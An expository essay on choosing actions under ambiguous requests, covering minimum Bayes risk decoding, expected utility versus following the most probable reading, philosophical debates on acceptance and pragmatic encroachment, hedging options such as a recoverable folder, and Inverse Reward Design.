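By 2025, the older approach was still the usual one in speech recognition. Jinnai (2025), in *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*, found that MBR decoding was more accurate in most tests. With the speech recogniser Whisper-large-v3, it cut the share of wrong words in clear recordings of read English from about 3.6% to 2.9%. It takes more computation, so it is better suited to recordings than to live speech. On noisy recordings of meetings, however, it raised the error rate from 38.0% to 56.8%. Jinnai traces this mainly to very short utterances. Weighing outcomes helps only if the scores separate good candidates from bad ones, and here they often didn't, because the scoring method Jinnai used gives "yes" no credit as a version of "yeah".

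Researchers working on language models now use the same idea to choose more than wording. In *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) had a model reply to students who had made a mistake in maths. Good teachers disagree about how to respond to such mistakes, so a second model estimated the probability that each of several teaching strategies was the right one. The program then wrote 32 replies and chose the one with the highest expected utility across all the strategies. A helper's problem is similar, because the strategies are like readings of a request and one reply can suit several of them. Average quality, as scored by a separate model, rose from 0.858 for a reply picked at random to 0.892. Choosing the reply with the best worst case scored only 0.809, because the program then favoured replies that suited the two weak strategies of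 giving generic answers and telling students the solution. The experiment didn't test following only the most probable strategy, so it supports the general method more than it counts against that shortcut.

Standard MBR decoding can only choose among the answers the model has produced. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) describes how to avoid this limit by putting the answers into a structured form in which a program can often calculate the best compromise directly. That compromise doesn't have to be one of the original answers, just as 17 lunches fits none of the three groups.

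A program that chooses outputs by their score on some measure may also look better on that measure than it really is. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), who organised a translation competition, warn that their automatic scores may favour systems that use MBR decoding or similar methods, and say that the official ranking will rely on human judges. A helper who has misjudged the payoffs can similarly choose an action that looks best only on the wrong scale.

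### The argument step by step

The case against always carrying out the most probable reading can be set out as follows.

1. A helper should choose the action with the highest expected utility.
2. Which reading is the most probable depends only on the credences.
3. Two requests can have the same readings and credences but differ in how bad the mistakes would be.
4. That difference can change which action has the highest expected utility.
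5. So a helper who always carries out the most probable reading will sometimes choose the wrong action.

In both the office with backups and the office without them, the helper has a credence of 0.7 that the request means deleting everything and 0.3 that it means deleting only the drafts. The helper should delete everything if there are backups, but only the drafts if there are none. Acting on the most probable reading would mean deleting everything in both offices, which is wrong in the one without backups.

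The second premise is true by definition, and the fourth follows from the payoff tables for the two offices. The third holds if the speaker doesn't know whether the office keeps backups. Whether it does then has no effect on what the speaker meant or how they put it, so a helper who knows the answer has the same credences in both offices. If the speaker did know, the credences might differ, because some speakers may choose their words more carefully when a mistake would be serious.

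The first premise is more controversial, because some philosophers and economists reject expected utility as a general rule. But the argument doesn't need that premise. It needs only the claim that the helper should delete everything in the office with backups and only the drafts in the office without them. Even worst-case reasoning, despite its faults, gives these answers. With backups, the worst result is 5 for deleting everything and 4 for deleting only the drafts. Without backups, the worst result is −100 for deleting everything and 4 for deleting only the drafts. Anyone defending the shortcut would have to say that a 30% chance of permanently destroying signed reports should make no difference to what the helper does.

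### Why following the obvious reading usually works

People usually do well by acting on the obvious meaning of a request, which fits the conditions above. In most everyday requests, the obvious reading is very probable, or a mistake takes only a minute to fix. A helper who brings the wrong mug can go back for the other one.

In speech recognition, the two rules often choose the same transcription. Schlüter and colleagues compared the most probable transcription with those chosen by two methods of minimising expected word errors. All three were the same for 95.8% of segments in a test based on the *Wall Street Journal*, and for 79.4% and 73.5% in tests on Spanish and English speeches from the European Parliament, where the segments were longer. Overall, minimising expected word errors brought a small gain. In the newspaper test, it reduced the error rate from 3.95% to 3.78%.

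The shortcut did well mostly because of the easy cases. In the newspaper test, the error rate was 3.3% where the methods agreed. Where they disagreed, the most probable transcription had 16.6% of its words wrong, compared with 13.2% for the better of the two alternatives. *Does the cost function matter in Bayes decision rule?* (2012) similarly concludes, from mathematical analysis and simulations, that large gains are likely only when the initial error rate is high. These studies also measure errors as distances, counting each wrong word the same, so they have no equivalent of a mistake that is 18 times as bad as its opposite.

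A helper can be right most of the time and still do badly overall. Suppose a helper gets a hundred requests like the one in the office without backups, each with a credence of 0.9 in the broad reading, and the credences are accurate. A helper who deletes everything each time will be right 90 times and wrong 10 times, for a total payoff of 90 × 10 − 10 × 100 = −100. A helper who deletes only the drafts will misjudge what the speaker wanted 90 times, but the total payoff will be 90 × 4 + 10 × 10 = 460.

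The first helper would score far higher than the second if we counted only correct interpretations. *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes* explains that, for computer programs that sort things into categories, the share of wrong answers is a special case of expected cost, which can give different mistakes different weights. A good record on everyday requests, where the mistakes are all small, is therefore weak evidence of how well the same habit will work when one mistake is much worse than the rest.

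The habit is still useful because comparing the possible outcomes takes time, and a request about mugs wouldn't justify it. A helper can go with the obvious reading by default and compare outcomes only when one of the actions would be hard to reverse. In the office, the word "permanently" on the delete button would be enough reason to make the comparison.

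## Whether the stakes belong in the interpretation or only in the choice

In the office without backups, the helper leaves the signed reports alone while still thinking that the speaker probably wanted them gone. This makes sense only if the danger of permanent deletion bears on what to do and not on what the speaker meant. On this view, the separation thesis, the evidence determines the helper's credence in each interpretation, and values matter only when the helper chooses an action.

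To state it exactly, write E for all the helper's evidence and P(r | E) for the probability of reading r given that evidence.

credence in r = P(r | E)

This formula contains no payoffs, which come in only when the helper compares expected utilities. If the payoffs change while E stays the same, the credences should therefore stay the same, and two helpers with the same evidence but different payoffs should agree about what the speaker probably meant, even if they act differently. The thesis is about what helpers ought to think, although real helpers may well let their fears affect how they interpret a request. It also doesn't cover actions that produce evidence, such as asking the speaker.

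Put like this, the thesis may seem too obvious to need defending, but philosophers and lawyers have given serious reasons to doubt it.

### Saying "I take you to mean"

Eventually a helper has to tell someone how it interprets a request, as in "I take you to mean everything from past years". That sentence doesn't include a credence such as 0.7, so how sure does the helper have to be before saying it?

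Rudner (1953) asked the same question about scientists in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science. If a helper who says "I take you to mean X" has accepted a hypothesis about the speaker, then the stakes are already part of the interpretation.

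Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that accepting hypotheses isn't the scientist's job. Suppose tests make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be good enough for inoculating a pet monkey but not a child, so neither accepting nor rejecting the hypothesis would serve both the vet and the doctor. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because it is stricter than the vet needs. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist give both of them the probability and let each decide.

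Suppose, similarly, that the office helper passes the request on to two colleagues, one who will move the computer files to an archive and one who will shred the paper copies. If the helper says "She means everything from past years," the first colleague can safely act on it, but the second may shred papers she wanted to keep. Saying "Probably everything from past years, but there's a 30% chance she means only the drafts" gives both colleagues the information they need.

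Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, and that accepting this hypothesis requires a value judgement, as accepting any other does. Jeffrey answered that the scientist needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. Jeffrey seems right on this point, because a helper can be 70% confident without first judging how confident they are.

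Still, Rudner was partly right, because a helper has to decide when to stop looking for evidence. Before saying "70%", the helper could have reread the speaker's old emails to see how she uses the word "reports", and it makes sense to read more of them when a mistake would be serious. Doerfler (2018), in *High-Stakes Interpretation*, makes the same point about judges. When more is at stake, it is reasonable for them to consider more evidence, and a closer look may show that a text is less simple than it seemed. This is compatible with the separation thesis, because the stakes affect how much evidence the helper gathers but not what that evidence supports. A helper who reads twenty emails may end up with different credences from one who reads none, but the difference comes from what was in the emails.

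Jeffrey admitted that his own view had great difficulties. It requires a satisfactory theory of probability, and it doesn't much resemble actual science, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability. People don't usually attach probabilities to what they say in ordinary conversation either. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion partly by considering the form in which scientific advisers have to report their results. A helper may likewise have to fill in a work order with a single box for "files to delete", and the helper's values will influence what goes in it.

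But filling in the box is an action, and the thesis allows values to influence actions. Jeffrey quotes the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who thought it a mistake to call such a decision "accepting" a hypothesis. People are deciding on an action, and though it may be the one they would choose if they knew the hypothesis was true, choosing it isn't the same as holding the hypothesis true.

### Accepting a reading without believing it

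A helper may write "drafts only" in the box while thinking that reading is probably wrong. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, calls this attitude acceptance in a context. He argues that it can be reasonable to accept something in one setting that one wouldn't accept in another, even without fully believing it in either.

Lynch (2022), in *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction*, retells Bratman's main example. Someone planning a construction project has to decide whether to do it all at once or in two parts, and each contractor can give only a range of possible costs. Running out of money halfway would be much worse than having some left over, so the planner takes it for granted that every cost will be at the top of its range. But if offered a bet on the actual total, with the closest guess winning,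 the planner would guess differently. Similarly, a driver on a narrow winding road assumes a car is coming round every blind bend, even while believing there probably isn't one.

The helper in the office can likewise accept the narrow reading when deciding what to delete. The same helper might accept the broad reading when booking the shredding company, if cancelling a booking is free but making one at short notice is expensive. These choices don't contradict each other. As Lynch explains, philosophers who distinguish acceptance from belief regard acceptance as voluntary and tied to a context, and belief as neither. At any point in the afternoon, if a colleague offered an even bet on what the speaker meant, the helper should bet on the broad reading.

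If the helper says "I take you to mean the drafts," the speaker may hear a sincere opinion when the helper is only describing a precaution. "I'll treat this as just the drafts for now" avoids the problem. MacFarlane (2023), in *Belief*, asks what outright belief is for, once people have credences to guide their actions, and suggests that its purpose is to coordinate with others. This fits the office example well, since a speaker can respond to a plain statement more easily than to a list of probabilities. But she needs to know whether the statement describes what the helper thinks or is going to do.

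### Whether high stakes take away knowledge

The next challenge comes from pragmatic encroachment, the view that whether someone knows something can depend partly on what is at stake for them. The best-known examples are a pair of stories by the philosopher Keith DeRose, which Doerfler quotes. A man drives past his bank on a Friday afternoon and sees long queues. He was there on a Saturday two weeks ago, and it was open until noon. In the first story, it doesn't much matter when he pays in his salary, so it seems fine for him to say that he knows the bank will be open tomorrow. In the second, he has the same evidence, but he has just written a large cheque that will bounce unless he pays in the money before Monday. Now it seems right for him to say that he doesn't know, and had better go in and make sure.

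Fantl and McGrath (2002), in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, give the example of a train in Boston. A passenger who would mildly prefer an express asks the man beside him whether the train makes all the little stops, such as Foxboro. A casual answer is good enough for this passenger, but not for someone whose career depends on getting to Foxboro.

They also have an argument that doesn't rely only on how the examples strike people. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of their later book, *Knowledge in an Uncertain World*, they hold that if you know something, it is warranted enough to justify you in doing anything at all. Suppose there are no backups and the helper's credence in the broad reading is 0.9. Deleting everything isn't justified, because the threshold for doing so is about 0.948. It would be justified if the helper knew that the speaker wanted everything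 deleted, so the helper doesn't know this. In an office with backups, the argument gives no reason to deny that a helper with the same evidence knows what the speaker wanted.

Doerfler applies the idea to courts, which often find a law less clear when more depends on it. Critics tend to suspect bad faith. Doerfler argues that calling a text "clear" amounts to claiming to know what it means, and that this claim is harder to justify when a mistake would be serious. He doesn't take sides among three explanations of the bank stories:

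- Jason Stanley thinks that knowledge itself requires stronger evidence when the stakes are higher.
- DeRose thinks that the word "know" shifts its standard with the conversation, as "tall" does between gymnasts and basketball players.
- Jessica Brown thinks that the man knows in both stories, but that saying so when the cheque might bounce would suggest that his evidence is better than it is.

Doerfler says they share a basic insight, which is that people need more justification to act on a premise when more is at stake.

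That insight is about acting, though, and the separation thesis already allows for it. In the second bank story, DeRose says the man is as confident as before that the bank will be open, but he now has to be more confident before driving home.

This also explains why high stakes can seem to create new readings. Doerfler says that interpretations of a law that would otherwise look tortured can become available when enough depends on the case. In the office with backups, the narrow reading affects what the helper should do only if its credence is above about 0.55. Without backups, the threshold is about 0.05. If the chance that the speaker meant only the drafts is 10% in both offices, a helper could reasonably ignore it in the first and worry about it a great deal in the second.

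What matters is how bad the possible mistakes are relative to each other, not the size of the stakes. Doerfler gives the example of a bomb that is in one of two buildings, when the bomb squad has time to search only one. The stakes are very high, but the squad should go to the more likely building because the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Weatherson (2024) similarly thinks that people lose knowledge when they face long odds rather than high stakes. He knows what he had for breakfast but wouldn't bet on it at a billion to one.

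If Stanley is nevertheless right about knowledge, then a separation thesis about knowledge is false, because whether the helper knows what the speaker meant depends partly on whether there are backups. The thesis about credences would not be affected. Whether that is enough depends on whether a helper needs knowledge in order to act, as some philosophers believe.

Rich (2021), in *The key to the knowledge norm of action is ambiguity*, discusses an apparent counterexample to that norm by Mueller and Ross. Elvis is worried about his blue suede shoes and gives rain a probability of 0.4. Buying an umbrella costs him 20 whatever the weather, and getting caught in the rain without one costs 50.01. The expected cost of going without is 0.4 × 50.01 = 20.004, slightly more than the umbrella, so he should buy it. But he can hardly know that the chance of rain is above 0.39992, the point where the two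 options are equally good, so it seems he can act properly without the relevant knowledge.

Rich defends the requirement by arguing that expected utility is the wrong theory for someone whose evidence is too vague to support such an exact number. The office example doesn't depend on this dispute. As Rich points out, people can know probabilities, for instance that rain is between 70% and 80% likely. The helper can likewise know that the broad reading is likely and that the narrow one is a real possibility, which is enough to decide to leave the signed reports alone.

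To contradict the thesis, one would have to hold the more radical view that the stakes change how strongly the evidence supports a reading. This view has the strange consequence that if the helper quietly installed backup software on Tuesday, lowering the stakes, it could become more probable that the speaker had wanted everything deleted on Monday.

### When the stakes are evidence about what the speaker meant

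Stakes properly change the credences in one way. People tend to word an order more carefully when they know that nobody can undo it. If the speaker had wanted the signed reports gone and had known that deletion was permanent, she would probably have added something like "including the signed copies", so the omission is evidence that she didn't want them deleted.

Suppose the helper starts with a probability of 0.7 that the speaker meant everything (the broad reading) and 0.3 that she meant only the drafts (the narrow one), then learns that she knows deletion is permanent. The 0.7 already reflects her choice of the words "old reports", so the helper shouldn't count that again, but it now matters that she added nothing to them. The helper estimates that, knowing deletion is permanent, she would add nothing 20% of the time if she meant everything and 70% of the time if she meant only the drafts.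 For simplicity, assume that learning what she knows has no other bearing on which reading is right.

| | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Credence before | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Chance of leaving the phrase bare | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Credence after (product ÷ 0.35) | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The narrow reading is now more probable. Deleting only the drafts was already the better choice, but now it also fits the most probable reading. So with careful speakers, the most probable reading and the best action should conflict less often than the original example suggests.

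How far the credences move depends on how often the speaker would leave the phrase unqualified under each reading. If she never qualifies anything, they don't move, because she would use the same words whichever she meant. If she would leave the phrase unqualified half the time when she meant everything, and still 70% of the time when she meant the narrow reading, the credence in the broad reading falls only to 0.625. With the 70% unchanged, the narrow reading becomes the more probable one only if she would leave the phrase unqualified less than 30% of the time when she meant everything.

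It isn't obvious how common such careful speakers are. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy defends a related idea about American law by arguing that people ordinarily expect clearer authorisation for broad grants of power than for narrow ones. In *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, Tobia, Walters and Slocum tested whether ordinary Americans share the intuitions behind the everyday examples that supporters of this idea rely on. The results undermined the claim that the legal rule reflects how people ordinarily understand language. That research is about statutes, so it is little evidence of how one person in an office words a request to delete files. But it is a good reason to base the 0.2 and the 0.7 on experience of the particular speaker rather than on apparent common sense.

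### Why this isn't double counting

The permanence of deletion now seems to count twice, in the credences and in the payoffs. This is legitimate because the credences depend on what the speaker thought would happen to the files, while the payoffs depend on what will actually happen to them. Either can change without the other, as the next table shows. It gives the expected utility of deleting everything, then that of deleting only the drafts.

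| | Backups exist | No backups |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker thinks deletion is permanent (credence in broad reading 0.4) | 7.0 and 7.6 | −56 and 7.6 |
| Speaker thinks deletion can be undone (credence in broad reading 0.7) | 8.5 and 5.8 | −23 and 5.8 |

In the top left case, deleting too much would be easy to undo, but the helper should still delete only the drafts, because the speaker wrongly believed that deletion was permanent and still didn't say explicitly that she wanted everything gone. In the bottom right case, the real danger is greatest, but her wording doesn't reflect it because she didn't know about it.

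A helper who uses the same fact twice for the same purpose is double counting. Doerfler makes a similar objection to the legal scholar Richard Re, who suggested that courts require extra clarity when the most natural reading of a law conflicts with its purpose. Doerfler objects that courts have already used the purpose to work out which reading is the most natural. In the office example, the threshold for deleting everything is as high as 0.948 because deletion is dangerous. Suppose all the evidence, including the speaker's wording, gives the broad reading a credence of 0.96, which is high enough to justify deleting everything. A helper who first lowers that credence to 0.9 because of the danger will keep the signed reports, but the threshold already accounts for the danger.

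### Wishful reading

Suppose that the narrow reading takes five minutes to carry out and the broad one takes all afternoon. The helper wants to go home and decides that the speaker must have meant the drafts. Like the reasoning about careful speakers, this starts from the consequences and ends with a different credence, but here the helper's plans for the afternoon had no influence on the speaker's choice of words. A consequence counts as evidence only if it affects how likely the speaker was to say what she said, usually because she knew about it and cared.

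Fear can distort a reading as easily as laziness can, and it is harder to spot because it looks like prudence. Lynch discusses the philosopher Alfred Mele's example of Gordon, a CIA employee suspected of being a double agent. Gordon's parents and colleagues have roughly the same evidence. On Mele's account, the parents lean towards believing him innocent and the colleagues towards believing him guilty, because the consequences of a mistake are different for each group. Lynch argues that the colleagues may instead think Gordon is probably innocent and treat him as guilty to be on the safe side.

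The distinction affects what a helper says afterward. A helper who is unsure whether the request covered the signed reports, and keeps them to be safe, will say, "I've deleted the drafts, but you may have wanted the rest gone too." If fear has instead led the helper to conclude that the request covered only the drafts, the helper will just say that the job is done.

Evidence can also favour the more dangerous reading, whereas fear of a mistake pushes only towards the safer one. Suppose the speaker wrote, "Delete the old reports, and I know we can't get them back." The helper thinks she would add those last words 30% of the time if she meant everything and 5% of the time if she meant only the drafts. Starting from credences of 0.7 in the broad reading and 0.3 in the narrow one, the products are 0.21 and 0.015, so the credence in the broad reading rises to about 0.93. This is still slightly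 too low to justify deleting everything, but that is because of the harm a wrong deletion would do, which has no bearing on what she meant.

### What survives of the thesis

The stakes have some bearing on interpretation, because what the speaker believed about them can be evidence of what she meant, and they can rightly affect how long the helper spends looking for more evidence. But once the evidence is in, the payoffs give the helper no further reason to change the credences. A bystander with the same evidence and no interest in the outcome should have the same credences.

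The claim is hard to follow in practice because the numbers are often guesses. Jeffrey's worry about needing a satisfactory theory of probability applies here too. A nervous helper can choose 0.2 and 0.7 because they give a comfortable answer, and may not notice doing it. One safeguard is to count how often the speaker spelled out what she wanted in earlier orders for irreversible actions. If she didn't spell it out in eight of the last ten, and later turned out to have meant the drastic action every time, 0.2 is wrong, even if the helper would like to keep the signed reports.

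## Actions that serve several readings at once

A helper asked to delete the old reports could permanently delete everything from past years or delete only the drafts. Many people would instead move all the past-year reports to a folder where anyone in the office could recover them. The table adds this option to the payoffs for the office without backups.

| | Broad reading true | Narrow reading true | Expected utility (credences 0.7 and 0.3) |
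|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently delete everything from past years | 10 | −100 | −23 |
| Delete only the drafts | 4 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Move everything from past years to a recoverable folder | 9 | 6 | 8.1 |

If the speaker wanted everything gone, moving the files scores 9, because she only has to empty the folder. If she wanted only the drafts gone, it scores 6, because somebody has to put the signed reports back. Moving the files isn't the best action under either reading, but it has the highest expected utility, 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.1.

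An action like this is a hedge: it does acceptably under several readings, though it may be the best under none. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an exercise on whether you should always reject an act that is certain not to bring about the best outcome. The office example shows that you shouldn't, because the helper should move the files despite knowing in advance that one of the other two actions would have turned out better.

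The hedge also makes the exact credence less important. Write p for the credence in the broad reading. Moving the files beats deleting only the drafts when

9p + 6(1 − p) > 4p + 10(1 − p)

which means p has to be above 4/9, or about 0.444. It beats deleting everything when

9p + 6(1 − p) > 10p − 100(1 − p)

which means p has to be below 106/107, or about 0.991. Suppose one helper gives the broad reading a credence of 0.5 and another gives it 0.95. With only the first two actions to choose from, the first helper should delete only the drafts and the second should delete everything. Once the folder is available, both should move the files, and they no longer need to settle their disagreement about what the speaker meant.

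### The miners and the drugs

Two well-known philosophical puzzles have the same structure. In the miners puzzle, as the same course text tells it, rising water threatens ten miners who are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B. You don't know which shaft they are in, and you have enough sandbags to block only one.

| | Number saved if they are in A | Number saved if they are in B |
|---|---|---|
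| Sandbags at shaft A | 10 | 0 |
| Sandbags at shaft B | 0 | 10 |
| No shaft blocked | 9 | 9 |

If you block neither shaft, both fill halfway and only the shortest miner drowns. If you think the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five on average, while blocking neither saves nine. If you thought it 60% likely that they were in A, blocking A would still save only six on average. Blocking a shaft is better only if you are more than 90% sure that the miners are in it.

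The course text notes that many philosophers would disagree, because they think it wrong to sacrifice the shortest miner. This disagreement is about the payoffs: someone who thinks giving up on one miner is worse than risking all ten will put a lower number in the bottom row, and the same calculation will then favour blocking a shaft.

Frank Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, describes a doctor who has three drugs for a patient. The first will relieve the patient's complaint but not completely cure it. One of the other two will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but the doctor can't tell which is which. She should prescribe the first drug, even though she is certain that one of the others would do him more good.

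Some utilitarians answer the complaint that their theory is impractical by telling people to maximise expected utility. The philosopher Fred Feldman uses Jackson's case in a paper arguing that this reply fails. Whether or not he is right about ethics in general, Jill can choose without exact figures. She only has to see that an even chance of killing John is much worse than leaving him partly cured.

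In both puzzles, the two drastic options are symmetrical, so it is fairly easy to accept that you shouldn't gamble on either. In the office case, the helper thinks one reading is more than twice as likely as the other, but hedging is still the best choice.

### Four rules for choosing an action

Expected utility isn't the only rule that recommends moving the files, and the others are worth comparing because some of them need less information.

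One action dominates another if it does better under every reading. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 whatever the speaker meant. Deleting only the drafts and moving the files both dominate it, so the helper can rule it out without knowing how likely each reading is or how much better the other actions are. An action that dominates all the others also has the highest expected utility, since it scores highest under every reading and therefore has the highest weighted average.

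The course text warns that this reasoning is sound only if the choice of action doesn't affect which column is the true one. A student might reason that not studying is better whether they are going to pass or fail, but studying affects whether they pass. Requests normally meet the condition because the speaker's meaning was settled before the helper acted. The main weakness of dominance is that it often gives no answer, as in the office example, where none of the three actions dominates another.

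Maximin, or worst-case reasoning, picks the action whose worst payoff is highest. Minimax regret measures how far each action falls short of the best action under each possible reading, and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. Neither rule uses credences about which reading is true.

| | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Expected utility at 0.7 | Expected utility at 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
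| Delete everything | −100 | 110 | −23 | 9.45 |
| Delete only the drafts | 4 | 6 | 5.8 | 4.03 |
| Move everything | 6 | 4 | 8.1 | 8.985 |

At a credence of 0.7 in the broad reading, moving the files is the best choice under all three rules. At 0.995, deleting everything has a higher expected utility than moving the files, 9.45 to 8.985. Moving the files is still the best choice under the two cautious rules, as it would be at any credence.

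The case for expected utility is clearest over many requests. Suppose a thousand speakers make this request, and 995 of them want everything gone. Deleting everything each time gives a total utility of 9,450, while moving the files gives 8,985. Deleting makes five offices lose their signed reports for good, but if −100 accurately measures how bad each loss is, the convenience to the other 995 outweighs the harm.

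A helper may doubt the −100 payoff or the 0.995 credence. At a credence of 0.99, moving the files has a slightly higher expected payoff than deleting them, 8.97 to 8.90. To justify deleting everything, the helper would have to tell 0.995 from 0.99, and few people can judge a colleague's meaning that precisely. The cautious rules avoid this problem, which makes them attractive when the helper has no good basis for a credence. Maximin also guarantees a payoff of at least 6 if the payoffs are right.

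Their drawback is that they ignore what the helper does know. Maximin, for example, gives a farmer no reason to buy an antidote that might fail, even if the sheep will die without it. Minimax regret does better here, because not buying an antidote that would have worked loses 100 sheep unnecessarily, whereas buying one that fails wastes only its price.

Minimax regret has a different oddity. Adding an option that the rule rejects can change which of the others it selects. Suppose the helper could also delete the drafts and spend the afternoon indexing the signed reports. This scores 13 if the speaker wants to keep those reports and 0 if she wants them gone. Its largest regret is 10, so the rule rejects it. But the best possible score under the narrow reading is now 13 instead of 10, which raises the largest regret of moving the files from 4 to 7. The largest regret of deleting only the drafts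 is still 6, so the rule now selects that instead. The chance to make an index seems irrelevant to whether the helper should use the folder.

Expected utility doesn't have this problem, even if the helper calculates it from regrets. With the original three actions and a credence of 0.7, the average regrets are 33 for deleting everything, 4.2 for deleting only the drafts and 1.9 for moving the files. Each average is 10 minus the action's expected utility, so ranking the actions by lowest average regret gives the same order as ranking them by highest expected utility.

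### A robot that planned for the worst case

Some engineers have built maximin into a machine. A robot's designer often writes a reward function, which scores each thing the robot might do. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that the robot should treat this function as evidence of what the designer wants, much as a helper treats a request.

In their example, Alice wants her robot to reach a target quickly and to keep off the grass. She has only grass and dirt in mind when she writes the scores, and the robot then meets lava. A robot that takes the scores literally may drive straight in, because nothing in them penalises lava. The proposed robot asks how well each possible objective would explain what Alice wrote:

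chance of the written scores, given the true objective ∝ exp(β × how well a robot following those scores would do by the true objective on the map Alice had in mind)

The number β represents how good a designer the robot assumes Alice is. Alice's map had no lava, so an objective that penalises lava heavily explains her scores just as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore treats both as plausible. It samples from the plausible objectives and picks the route whose lowest score across the sample is highest.

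Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps of which 5% was lava. The robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that took the scores literally, even when it had no lava detector and worked from 50 raw measurements of the ground. It did less well when another program first sorted the ground into dirt, grass and target and Alice's scores applied to those labels, because this made it harder to work out which objectives fitted her scores and how unsure to be about them. In a simpler test with two sensors, one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The robot hedged by going to a target that both sensors recognised.

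The researchers chose worst-case planning because maximising expected reward amounts to planning with the average of all the plausible objectives, which ignores how much they disagree. This is true of their scoring system, but an average can still reflect a risk of disaster. If the robot thinks there is a 0.7 probability that strange ground is worth 10 and a 0.3 probability that it is worth −100, the average is −23, and a robot that maximises expected reward will go round it. Worst-case planning makes the biggest difference when the robot starts out thinking strange ground is as likely to be good as bad, so the average is near zero. More pessimistic starting assumptions might then work just as well.

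Worst-case planning also needs a common zero point, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain in an appendix. In the office example, suppose the helper adds 120 to every payoff under the narrow reading, so that deleting everything scores 20, deleting only the drafts 130 and moving the files 126. Each expected utility rises by 36 points, and the regrets don't change because the differences between the actions under each reading are the same as before. But the worst payoffs are now 10, 4 and 9, so a helper using maximin would delete everything. Anyone using maximin therefore has to justify comparing payoffs across readings.

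The researchers tried several reference points. If staying put scores zero under every objective, the robot tends not to move when it is very unsure. A helper who scores doing nothing as 0 under both readings is using the same reference point. In a preliminary test, the robot did best when the researchers gave a score of zero to the kind of behaviour it would have shown on Alice's original map, though they expected the right reference point to depend on the situation. A later paper, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), describes several ways to build in caution, such as planning for the worst case at each step or over the whole route, or comparing each place with a baseline.

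Whichever version it uses, a robot like this gives up possible benefits to stay safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, and would steer clear of a giant pot of gold.

### Kinds of hedge

Hedges work in several ways, and each has its own way of going wrong.

Moving the files to the folder in the office is a reversible version of what the speaker may have asked for. A helper who has to book one of two rooms can reserve both until the evening. These hedges work only if somebody notices the mistake and undoes it in time. Suppose the folder is emptied automatically after 30 days, and the probability that nobody misses the signed reports before then is q. If the narrow reading is true, moving the files is now worth 6(1 − q) − 100q on average, or 6 − 106q. At a credence of 0.7 in the broad reading, moving everything is better than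 deleting only the drafts as long as q is below about 7%. If the helper doesn't tell the speaker where the files have gone, q could easily be higher than that.

Another hedge is to carry out only the part of the request that both readings share. Deleting only the drafts completes the request on the narrow reading and starts it on the broad one. This works when doing more later is easier than undoing what has been done, as with permanent deletion. It fails when a half-finished job is worse than one never started. For example, moving only half of an office's accounts to a new accounting system might leave nobody able to balance the books.

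The helper can also start with the steps that every reading requires. If a speaker says, "Send the report to the team," and the company has two teams, the helper can check the figures and write a covering note before deciding who should get it. The helper won't regret these steps, since they would have to be done anyway. By the time the note is ready, the speaker may have said something that makes it clear which team she meant, but if nothing new turns up, the helper still has to choose.

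Requests for information often allow an answer that covers every reading. If someone asks, "What did we spend on travel last year?", a helper can give one figure for the calendar year and another for the financial year. A list of "top customers" can show both revenue and number of orders. This works because a helper can give two answers to a question, whereas an office can't both keep and destroy a report. But covering every reading takes more of the speaker's time, and the number of readings can grow quickly. A request that leaves ten things open, each with two possibilities, would need 1,024 answers.

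### When a hedge isn't worth taking

A simple test shows whether a hedge between two readings can ever be the best choice. Let R₁ be the regret of carrying out the narrow reading when the broad one is true, and R₂ the regret of carrying out the broad reading when the narrow one is true. Let h₁ and h₂ be the hedge's own regrets when the broad and narrow readings are true. Then there is some credence at which the hedge beats both outright choices if and only if

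h₁ ÷ R₁ + h₂ ÷ R₂ < 1

Each fraction is the loss that remains with the hedge, divided by the loss from a full mistake. For the folder, the fractions are 1/6 and 4/110, which add up to about 0.2, so the folder passes easily.

The test works because it compares the hedge with the two outright choices at the credence where those choices are equally good. The hedge has its best chance there, because moving the credence either way makes one of the outright choices safer. In the office example, the tie comes at about 0.948. Both outright choices then have an expected regret of about 5.7, while moving the files has one of about 1.2, or about a fifth as much. This ratio is the sum of the two fractions. If the sum were 1 or more, the hedge would be no better than the outright choices even at this credence.

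Compromises often fail this test. Suppose a speaker says, "Meet me at the station," in a town with two stations. A helper who waits halfway between them will miss her whichever station she meant, so each fraction is 1 and the sum is 2. Any hedge fails in the same way when every action other than the right one is equally bad. Under this zero-one loss, it is best to carry out the most probable reading. Ordering 17 lunches for a group of 10, 14 or 30 people makes sense only if a small error is less bad than a large one.

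The value of a hedge also depends on why the speaker made the request. If she wants the old reports gone because the disk is full, moving them to another folder on the same disk frees no space. That move might then score 2 if she wanted everything gone and 1 if she wanted only the drafts gone. Deleting only the drafts scores higher on both readings, at 4 and 10. The helper could look for another hedge, such as moving the files to a different disk, or ask the speaker.

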